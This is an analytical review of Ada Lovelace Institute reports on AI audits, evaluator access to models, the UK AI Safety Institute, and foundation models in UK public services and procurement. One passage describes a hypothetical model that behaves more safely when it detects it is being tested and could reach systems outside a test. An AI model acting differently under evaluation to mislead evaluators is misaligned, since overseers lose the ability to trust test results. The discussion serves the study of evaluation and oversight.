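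The reply to concerns about cost is that audits save companies from accidents and damaged reputations. This seems too optimistic. If the savings were reliable, more companies would already be paying for audits, and some interviewees for *Under the radar?* said that deployers had little interest in paying for evaluations. A better defence is that the public bears much of the harm from a bad system, so the supplier's savings are the wrong measure of an audit's value.

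To address the worry about poor-quality audits, the institute proposes that government certify auditors or approve their audits case by case, perhaps with a board to oversee them. It also argues that some delay is desirable, and that government could exempt prototypes and limited pilots with their own safety checks. That is sensible as long as pilots stay small, because a claimant who gets wrong advice from a pilot is no better off than one who gets it from a finished service.

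### What happened in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit and publish the results. In *Code & conduct*, Groves (2024) and colleagues at the institute and the American research organisation Data & Society studied the law, mainly by interviewing auditors and other experts.

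The test itself is simple. For each group, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

A ratio of 1 means the tool selects both groups at the same rate. The law sets no pass mark, but many auditors used the American convention that a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. In a published audit for NBC, the lowest ratio was 0.82, for Native American or Alaska Native men.

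Getting the data was much harder. Many employers did not record applicants' ethnicity or sex, and some took this to mean that they could not be biased. Some auditors guessed from applicants' names, which the law prohibits. One company assumed that half its applicants were men and half were women. The software vendor often held the information the auditor needed, but auditors had to press vendors for it because the city, after lobbying, had made employers rather than vendors responsible for commissioning audits.

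It was also unclear how independent the auditors were. The law barred auditors with a financial stake in the employer or the product, but some firms in this market prepared clients for audits, while others carried out the audits, advised on fixing problems or certified that an audit had been done properly. Groves wants to keep these roles separate, because a firm may otherwise end up checking its own advice. Without accreditation, employers also had little way to judge the firms' quality.

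By March 2024, Groves could find only about 20 published audits in a city with some 200,000 employers. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, since many may not have used such tools, and an employer could decide that the rules didn't cover its software because a person made the final decision. Some commissioned an audit but chose not to publish it. An employer could also keep using a tool after an audit showed bias. The law did give auditors a standard test, and it led some companies to adopt better practices that they might not have considered otherwise.

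The recommendations are for a clear definition of which systems the law covers, a body to oversee auditors and set standards for them, and a legal duty to give auditors data. Each country would need measures suited to its law and to each risk, with alternatives such as citizen review boards where numbers are inadequate. Results should be public and easy to understand, and people should be able to challenge them. Regulators should be able to impose serious penalties and keep failing products off the market.

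Most of this applies to the institute's plan for government audits, which would also need suppliers to provide data and auditors able to challenge them. As the buyer, government can refuse a system that does badly, which New York's job applicants could not do, but the 2023 proposal leaves open whether it should. Sound benefits advice is also far harder to define than a hiring ratio.

The institute returned to auditors' standards in *Going pro* (2025). According to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace: using market forces to professionalise AI assurance*, *Going pro* argued that market incentives could help make auditing a profession without formal regulation, but only if organisations agreed on definitions and practices. Relying on market incentives is more modest than imposing a legal duty, and New York's experience gives some reason to doubt that clients will demand rigour unless required to.

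### What an evaluator can see

Evaluators with the least access, often called black-box access, can only send prompts through an API and read the answers, as a customer does. This is enough for many benchmarks and some red teaming, but the evaluator usually sees a filtered system and cannot tell whether a safe answer came from the model or from a filter.

A developer can go further by providing a version without the filters, or by letting the evaluator fine-tune the model to find out how easily its safeguards can be removed. With white-box access, the evaluator can inspect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its internal workings to look for the causes of its behaviour. Access to training data, documents and staff is separate from access to the model. An evaluator might need the data to find out whether it included the test questions, and the documents to check what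 the developer knew before release.

More access is not always better, because copies of the weights can leak and training data may contain personal information that the law protects. Some people Jones and colleagues interviewed thought good practice required access to the weights, but another said the level of access should depend on the evaluation. The latter view seems right, because a department testing a benefits chatbot mainly needs realistic questions and warning when the model changes, whereas someone investigating whether a model hides dangerous abilities has a much better case for examining its internals.

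### Should access to models be compulsory?

The British government founded AISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had agreed to let it test their latest models before release, but the agreement was voluntary. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (May 2024) cited press reports that three of the four major developers had failed to provide this access. The access AISI did get was usually through an API and without the training data. A company could also let AISI test one version of a model and release another.

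The institute wanted Parliament to give AISI and other regulators the power to demand models, training data and documents, and to block unsafe releases. It compared the existing system to one in which a drug company sets the tests for its own drugs and the regulator has no power to reject the drugs. It also wanted AISI to work with sector regulators to test products in the settings where people use them. Like Stein and Dunlop, it suggested that industry fees could help pay for this.

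The case for voluntary agreements rests partly on expertise. Ministers argued in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that the first step was to understand the most advanced systems, which would then inform regulation. A law passed in 2023 would have had to specify tests that hardly anyone knew how to run. In a later statement on the UK Parliament website, a minister credited partnerships with leading companies for making scientific tests of new models possible. Companies may also be more open with a partner than with an inspector who can stop a launch. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, nonetheless said in 2024 that testing before release was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

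Many of the leading developers are also outside Britain. The institute's answer was to make access a condition of operating in a market of nearly 70 million people, though a company could then release its products later in Britain, or not at all. These are good arguments for having started with voluntary access, but weaker ones for keeping it voluntary. As AISI gains expertise, it can better specify what it needs, and companies with something to hide have the most reason to refuse voluntary access.

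Access seems to have improved. Anthropic reportedly gave AISI its next model before release in June 2024, and AISI (renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025) now describes testing leading systems before release as part of its work. In November 2025, Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* called it the only well-resourced body of its kind. But it is still a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not a regulator with the powers that the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed.

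The AI Safety Institute's new name also raised doubts about what it would test. In UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, the renamed body's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that security had been the focus from the start, while Birtwistle saw a move away from safety and towards national security. Six months later, MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025) reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute had set five tests for a planned AI bill, one of them concerning who would decide what "safe" means.

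### Models that recognise a test, and staff who talk to evaluators

Better access does not solve every problem with testing, because a model may behave differently if it detects a test. Suppose an evaluator gives two models an opportunity to attack someone else's software. The newer model attacks less often than the older one, but its output also mentions being tested more often. The newer model may be safer, better at detecting tests, or both.

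An evaluator that can only read a model's answers will struggle to tell these explanations apart, which strengthens the case for deeper access. Someone should also supervise the evaluator, because a test like this could do real harm if the model reached systems outside the test. *Safety first?* proposes giving AISI considerable power over companies but does not propose any controls on AISI's own experiments.

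An outside evaluator may also depend on what a developer's staff feel free to say. A company has legitimate reasons to control confidential information, but if employees fear for their jobs, the evaluator may never learn which problems to look for. The whistleblower protections that Stein and Dunlop wanted would help.

Compulsory access would make an evaluator less dependent on such conversations. But the powers in *Safety first?* would go to AISI and regulators. So a private evaluator like METR, a non-profit that studies advanced AI systems, would still need the developer's agreement unless the law gave accredited evaluators their own rights, as Jones and colleagues had recommended.

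## Foundation models in UK public services

A council or hospital has to decide whether it needs a foundation model before it commissions any test or audit. The Ada Lovelace Institute examined that decision in *Foundation models in the public sector*, an October 2023 review that also proposed audits before government use. Elliot Jones wrote the review, with substantive contributions from Renate Samson, Matt Davies, Lara Groves and Andrew Strait. Parker does not appear in its acknowledgements but wrote about the subject in essays from July 2024.

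Jones reviewed published material and held two roundtables, one with government product teams and one with industry and civil society. Contributors included officials from the Department for Work and Pensions and the National Audit Office, and staff from Palantir, Faculty, Accenture and Amazon's cloud business, all of which sell to government. Jones acknowledged that officials might keep to agreed positions and that outsiders might have preconceptions. The roundtables are therefore better evidence of what people planned to do with the models than of how well the models would work.

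### Informal use and silent statutes

In 2023 many public sector staff were already using chatbots without permission. One local authority leader discovered this at a staff away day. David Eaves, who studies digital government at University College London, compared it to Dropbox, which staff had also started using without involving their IT departments. Official use was limited to demonstrations and prototypes, and nobody at the roundtables knew of a live system open to large numbers of civil servants or the public.

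Central government guidance from June 2023 let civil servants use public chatbots with care, but barred them from entering personal or sensitive information. This also ruled out using a chatbot to draft a paper on a change of policy, because the official would have to tell it the new policy.

The institute also commissioned the barristers Robin Allen and Dee Masters, of the AI Law Consultancy, to survey UK law and the websites of public bodies between 27 June and 19 July 2023. They found no statute or regulation mentioning foundation models, large language models or the related terms they searched for. Data protection and equality law still applied. But many regulators could not be sure they had a clear legal power to act, and a regulator that acts without one may lose in court.

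Allen and Masters also listed nearly 40 major public bodies that had apparently made no public statement about the technology, including the tax authority and the Crown Commercial Service, which helps public bodies buy goods and services. The list is only a rough guide, as it includes the Central Digital and Data Office, whose June guidance the survey credited to the Cabinet Office.

### Deciding whether to use a model

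Jones advises public bodies to start from a problem, then ask whether an older tool would solve it better or more cheaply. They should test the idea against the seven principles of public life, the UK's standards for anyone in public office: selflessness, integrity, objectivity, accountability, openness, honesty and leadership. If the idea passes, they should run a small, low-risk pilot, avoid depending on one supplier, keep monitoring the system after launch and involve the public throughout.

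Jones briefly compares a tool that searches internal documents with a chatbot that advises the public, and considers the search tool less risky. Taking both through the whole sequence gives something like this:

| Check | Search tool for officials | Chatbot for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Officials cannot find earlier work in scattered files | People cannot find or understand the rules |
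| Older alternative | Keyword search, or better filing | Clearer web pages, or more call-centre staff |
| Hardest principle | Openness: can an official trace an answer to a document? | Accountability: who makes good the loss after wrong advice? |
| First pilot | One team and no sensitive files | A bot that only finds published guidance |
| Supplier dependence | Files end up in one supplier's format or cloud | The supplier can also change how the bot answers |
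| Monitoring | Officials report what the search missed | Staff must sample the answers, since users may not notice errors |
| Public involvement | Needed if the results affect decisions about people | Needed from the start, including from people who are offline |

The pilot matters most for the chatbot. Jones suggests that a bot that retrieves published documents would suit an early trial, even though the public would use it. The risk depends more on whether the system writes the advice itself than on who uses it. A retrieval bot could still send a claimant to the wrong page, but it would not invent a rule about part-time earnings.

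For the same reason, internal search is not always safer than a chatbot. If a caseworker decides a claim using a summary that leaves out a document, the claimant, who never sees the summary, is even less likely than a chatbot user to discover the mistake. Jones proposes correcting such errors through training and human oversight, but also warns that people tend to defer to automated systems, which makes oversight less reliable.

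The first check can also fail, because a department may define its problem narrowly. Roundtable participants worried that government thought mainly about efficiency. A welfare department could use a model to run punitive practices faster, or to find people who are entitled to benefits but do not claim them. The department could count either as an improvement, depending on what it thinks the service is for. Jones points out that some people who do not claim may also prefer that the state not find them. This is a good reason to involve the public before the department chooses a tool.

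Some participants wanted government to train its own model, nicknamed BritGPT, at a proposed cost of between £200m and £1bn. The institute doubted that a rival to GPT-4 would bring benefits in proportion to its cost. That seems right, since government would have had to pay again for each new generation of models. Eaves suggested instead that the public sector be a "fast follower" that adopts technology once others have proved it.

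The trade press mostly relayed the institute's advice. Computer Weekly's *Public sector buyers of AI tech must interrogate its suitability* quoted a companion briefing that called the benefits "unproven", and the law firm Burges Salmon summarised the briefing in *Public sector use of AI*. The Public and Commercial Services Union, which represents civil servants, thought the institute's guidance would not be enough. Its general secretary, Mark Serwotka, told Tech Monitor that the union had no objection in principle to AI introduced with unions' agreement, but wanted legal regulation so that workers shared the benefits. The union's criticism has some merit, because Jones discusses harm to workers at length but does not make their agreement a condition of introducing AI.

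### Buyers who know less than sellers

Parker and Davies wrote the Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI in the public sector* (2024) for the Labour government that had taken office two weeks earlier. They ask three questions about any AI tool: whether it works, whether it works well enough for everyone, and whether it works in context, in the hospital or classroom as well as in a test.

An average accuracy rate can hide differences between groups of users. A chatbot that answers 95% of questions correctly might be right 98% of the time for nine-tenths of its users and only 68% of the time for the rest, who perhaps write in a second language. Jones had warned that models generally perform worse in less widely spoken languages, and that refugees and asylum seekers are among the people most likely to speak them.

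Parker and Davies argue that public bodies struggle to answer these questions because suppliers keep important information private or have never collected it. Buyers then rely too much on sales pitches. Parker and Davies therefore see regulating developers as part of the same job as improving public services, and say binding rules on testing before release are an urgent first step. They also want stricter conditions for suppliers, more skilled buyers and perhaps an independent advice service like the agency that once advised schools on technology.

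This argument is persuasive on the first question but weaker on the third, because a council would still have to test a tool in its own setting, as Brown argued. Regulation would make those tests cheaper, since the council would not have to start from nothing.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Buying AI* (2024) examined the help available to councils in England when they buy AI. Its researchers analysed 16 pieces of legislation, guidance and policy, and found more than 50 overlapping terms for benefit to society, including 14 related to fairness and eight to transparency. Equality law requires councils to consider inequality, for example, but the documents do not make clear how to do that in a tender. They also give little practical help with asking suppliers for data to test. The researchers wanted simpler guidance, agreed definitions, and measures of success that councils set before buying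 and check after launch.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Local government needs better support for responsible procurement of AI* (2024) lists Anna Studman as lead author and includes Parker's comments on the findings. Parker cited the scandal over Horizon, the faulty Post Office accounting software that led to wrongful convictions, as a warning about the consequences of poor procurement. In Global Government Forum's December 2024 column *Buying AI*, Parker added that Horizon was essentially "a set of networked tills", so a public sector that could not scrutinise it was poorly prepared for AI.

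Parker's column also drew on a second study, for which the institute spoke to councils, central government and companies. Some councils were unsure what AI could do or whether they could share residents' data, and people described projects that left out patchy data on race and ethnicity. That makes Parker and Davies's second question very hard to answer. Mavis Machirori led the study, which called for a temporary national taskforce to write contract templates and test practical solutions (Ada Lovelace Institute, *UK Government should establish a national taskforce*, 2024).

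Councils told the institute that they could not hold suppliers to account or get important information from them, and shared contracts would help with this. Jones partly missed this problem when arguing that government can use its market power to demand high standards. Government as a whole may have that power, but a single council is one of the small buyers that Brown worried about.

Dependence on a supplier makes this worse. A department that builds a service around one company's data formats and cloud hosting may find it too expensive to switch. Jones recommends common standards that make switching easier. These need to be in the first contract, because the department has less bargaining power once it depends on the supplier.

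The Local Government Association, which represents councils, was "broadly supportive" of the first study, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Local authorities being left without adequate support to procure AI*. The law firm Capsticks said in *Procurement in AI* (2025) that the findings were unlikely to be news to local authority staff. The industry body techUK held a workshop in March 2026 and reported that buyers' questions about liability, transparency and data ownership were still unanswered.

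*Guaranteeing public sector adoption of trustworthy AI*, a University of Bristol policy paper, raises a more basic objection: government should not leave this job to procurement. Public buyers lack digital skills and rely on consultants. They also have a conflict of interest, because they write the safeguards into contracts for systems they want to use. Better guidance and templates would help with skills but not with the conflict. This strengthens Parker and Davies's case for outside regulation, though it suggests regulating public bodies as well as developers.

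### Finding out what government uses

Parker and Davies also complained that nobody in government had an overall view of its AI tools. In a 2023 National Audit Office survey, 37% of public bodies said they were using AI, and another 37% were piloting or planning it. Parker and Davies wanted every team to complete an ATRS record, publish it promptly once a tool entered a pilot or went live, and update it when the tool changed or the team stopped using it.

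Judging how complete the ATRS register is would require a separate list of the tools that public bodies use, as well as a count of published records. Contracts could supply part of that list. The Open Contracting Partnership's *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI* (2025) reports that UK government AI contracts for 2025 had reached £573m by August, more than in the whole of 2024. Officials could check which of these purchases have an ATRS record, but they would miss chatbots that staff use informally and models added by software updates.

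### Does time saved mean money saved?

The optimistic case for AI rests on the pressure public services face and on several large estimates of the potential benefits. In 2023 the Central Digital and Data Office estimated that AI could automate almost a third of civil service tasks. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that favours rapid adoption, estimated possible public sector productivity gains of £40bn. Later government estimates of savings and productivity benefits ran as high as £45bn a year and informed the 2025 Spending Review.

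Parker, in *Harder, better, faster, stronger*, a 2024 essay for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, an anti-poverty charity, questions how people arrive at such figures. In simplified form, a like-for-like estimate is

saving = hours spent on a task × share of those hours that AI can replace × hourly cost of staff

The Central Digital and Data Office had not assessed the cost or feasibility of the gains it identified, which assume that nothing else changes. Parker argues that a new tool changes how people behave: professionals may defer to it, ignore it or learn to game it, while members of the public who lose trust may turn to other services.

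Suppose a tool cuts a worker's weekly note-writing from five hours to two, but checking its notes takes an hour and a half. The worker saves an hour and a half a week, half of the three hours a simple estimate would give. That doesn't include the cost of the software to the employer.

Parker also mentions criticism of the Tony Blair Institute for using ChatGPT to sort tasks into those AI could and could not do. This is the less important objection, because people could sort the tasks badly too and models have improved considerably since then. Even a perfect list of what AI can do would not show how much a department would save by using it.

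Parker's main example is the analysis of public consultations. The government's Incubator for AI was piloting a tool called Consult, and claimed that automation could save most of the £80m a year government spends on this work. Parker accepts that automation would save thousands of hours, but fears that officials would miss the one story that might change their minds. She also fears that people might be less willing to respond if they knew a machine would read their answers.

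Parker concedes that the existing method is often "a regimented coding process", so the objection is stronger against replacing human readers than against using Consult. Officials could use the tool to sort the responses, then read a random sample and the most unusual ones themselves. They may also need help with the volume, since Jones had warned that people could use language models to flood a consultation with invented responses.

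In 2024 Parker wrote that there was very little evidence of AI improving complex policy work, and quoted a Goldman Sachs researcher who had found no transformative use of generative AI. Both remarks were fair at the time but now understate what the technology can do. The benefit to the public sector is less clear, though people still cite the large estimates. A speaker, Mulgrew, used the £40bn figure at a 2026 conference, where the organiser, AI Engineer, noted that it described an opportunity, not savings that government had already made.

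### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Diane Coyle, a Cambridge professor of public policy, cites a council's claim that AI has saved its adult social care workers 44% of their administrative time and helped it start to reduce a backlog. The saving is large but applies only to administration, so if paperwork takes a third of the working week, it amounts to about 15% of the week. Coyle thinks many pilots show great promise but will be difficult to extend across the public sector.

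The institute's most hopeful evidence also comes from social work, where its researchers studied tools that transcribe and write up social workers' conversations. According to Global Government Forum's *All posts by Imogen Parker*, Parker wrote in February 2026 that the tools could give social workers considerably more time with people in their care, but could cause serious problems if nobody reviewed the output properly.

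In May, Parker (2026) returned to the study in *Measuring up*. Social workers differed widely in how long they spent checking transcripts. They hoped to spend the time saved on relationships with families, but some managers implied they might raise caseloads instead.

Productivity is the ratio of what a service produces to what it uses. A company that spends £50m to make £200m of umbrellas is twice as productive as one that spends £100m to make the same amount. Public services rarely have a market price, so the Office for National Statistics counts quantity, such as the number of knee operations, and adjusts for quality, such as how well patients recover. If social workers take on more cases, their measured output rises, but productivity may fall if the quality of their work drops or more of them resign.

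Parker introduced a briefing by Sumedha Deshmukh and Matt Davies, who had reviewed studies of AI and public sector productivity. They found gains in some studies, losses in others, and little evidence from use at scale. Most studies measured time or cost but not whether services improved. Few included the full cost of the technology over its lifetime, and researchers rarely checked after a pilot whether the gains had lasted. Some researchers asked staff to estimate how much time they had saved but gave them no way to answer that a task now took longer. Technology companies also influenced much of the research and its presentation.

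Markson's *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* (2026), a news report on the briefing, also raises the problem that the civil service now has tools that automate these methods of estimating savings. An error in the method could therefore spread to many departments at once. The UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician’s Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* supports some of this caution, acknowledging that there was no unified view on whether such improvements were feasible or what they would cost.

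Deshmukh and Davies recommend that researchers report ranges instead of single figures, measure errors and quality as well as time, and check what staff say against what they do. These recommendations are reasonable, but the institute's own transcription study does not follow all of them. The study was small, and its case for better services relies partly on what social workers expected to happen. A council could get stronger evidence by giving a tool to half its teams first and, after a year, comparing their caseloads, errors and resignations with those of the other teams.

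In May 2025, Parker proposed a permanent body to organise work of this kind in *Do we need a ‘What Works Centre’ for public sector AI?*. It would be an AI version of the centres that already collect evidence on policies in fields such as education and policing. Parker argued for better evaluation again in January 2026. A shared body could also save hundreds of councils from having to discover separately that a transcription tool misses the same details.

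In May 2026 Parker welcomed government plans for an AI Economics Institute modelled on AISI. The institute could do some of the work of a What Works centre, but Parker had argued that such a centre would reassure the public only if it was sufficiently independent. Independence may be harder for an institute set up by a government that has already built AI savings into its spending plans.
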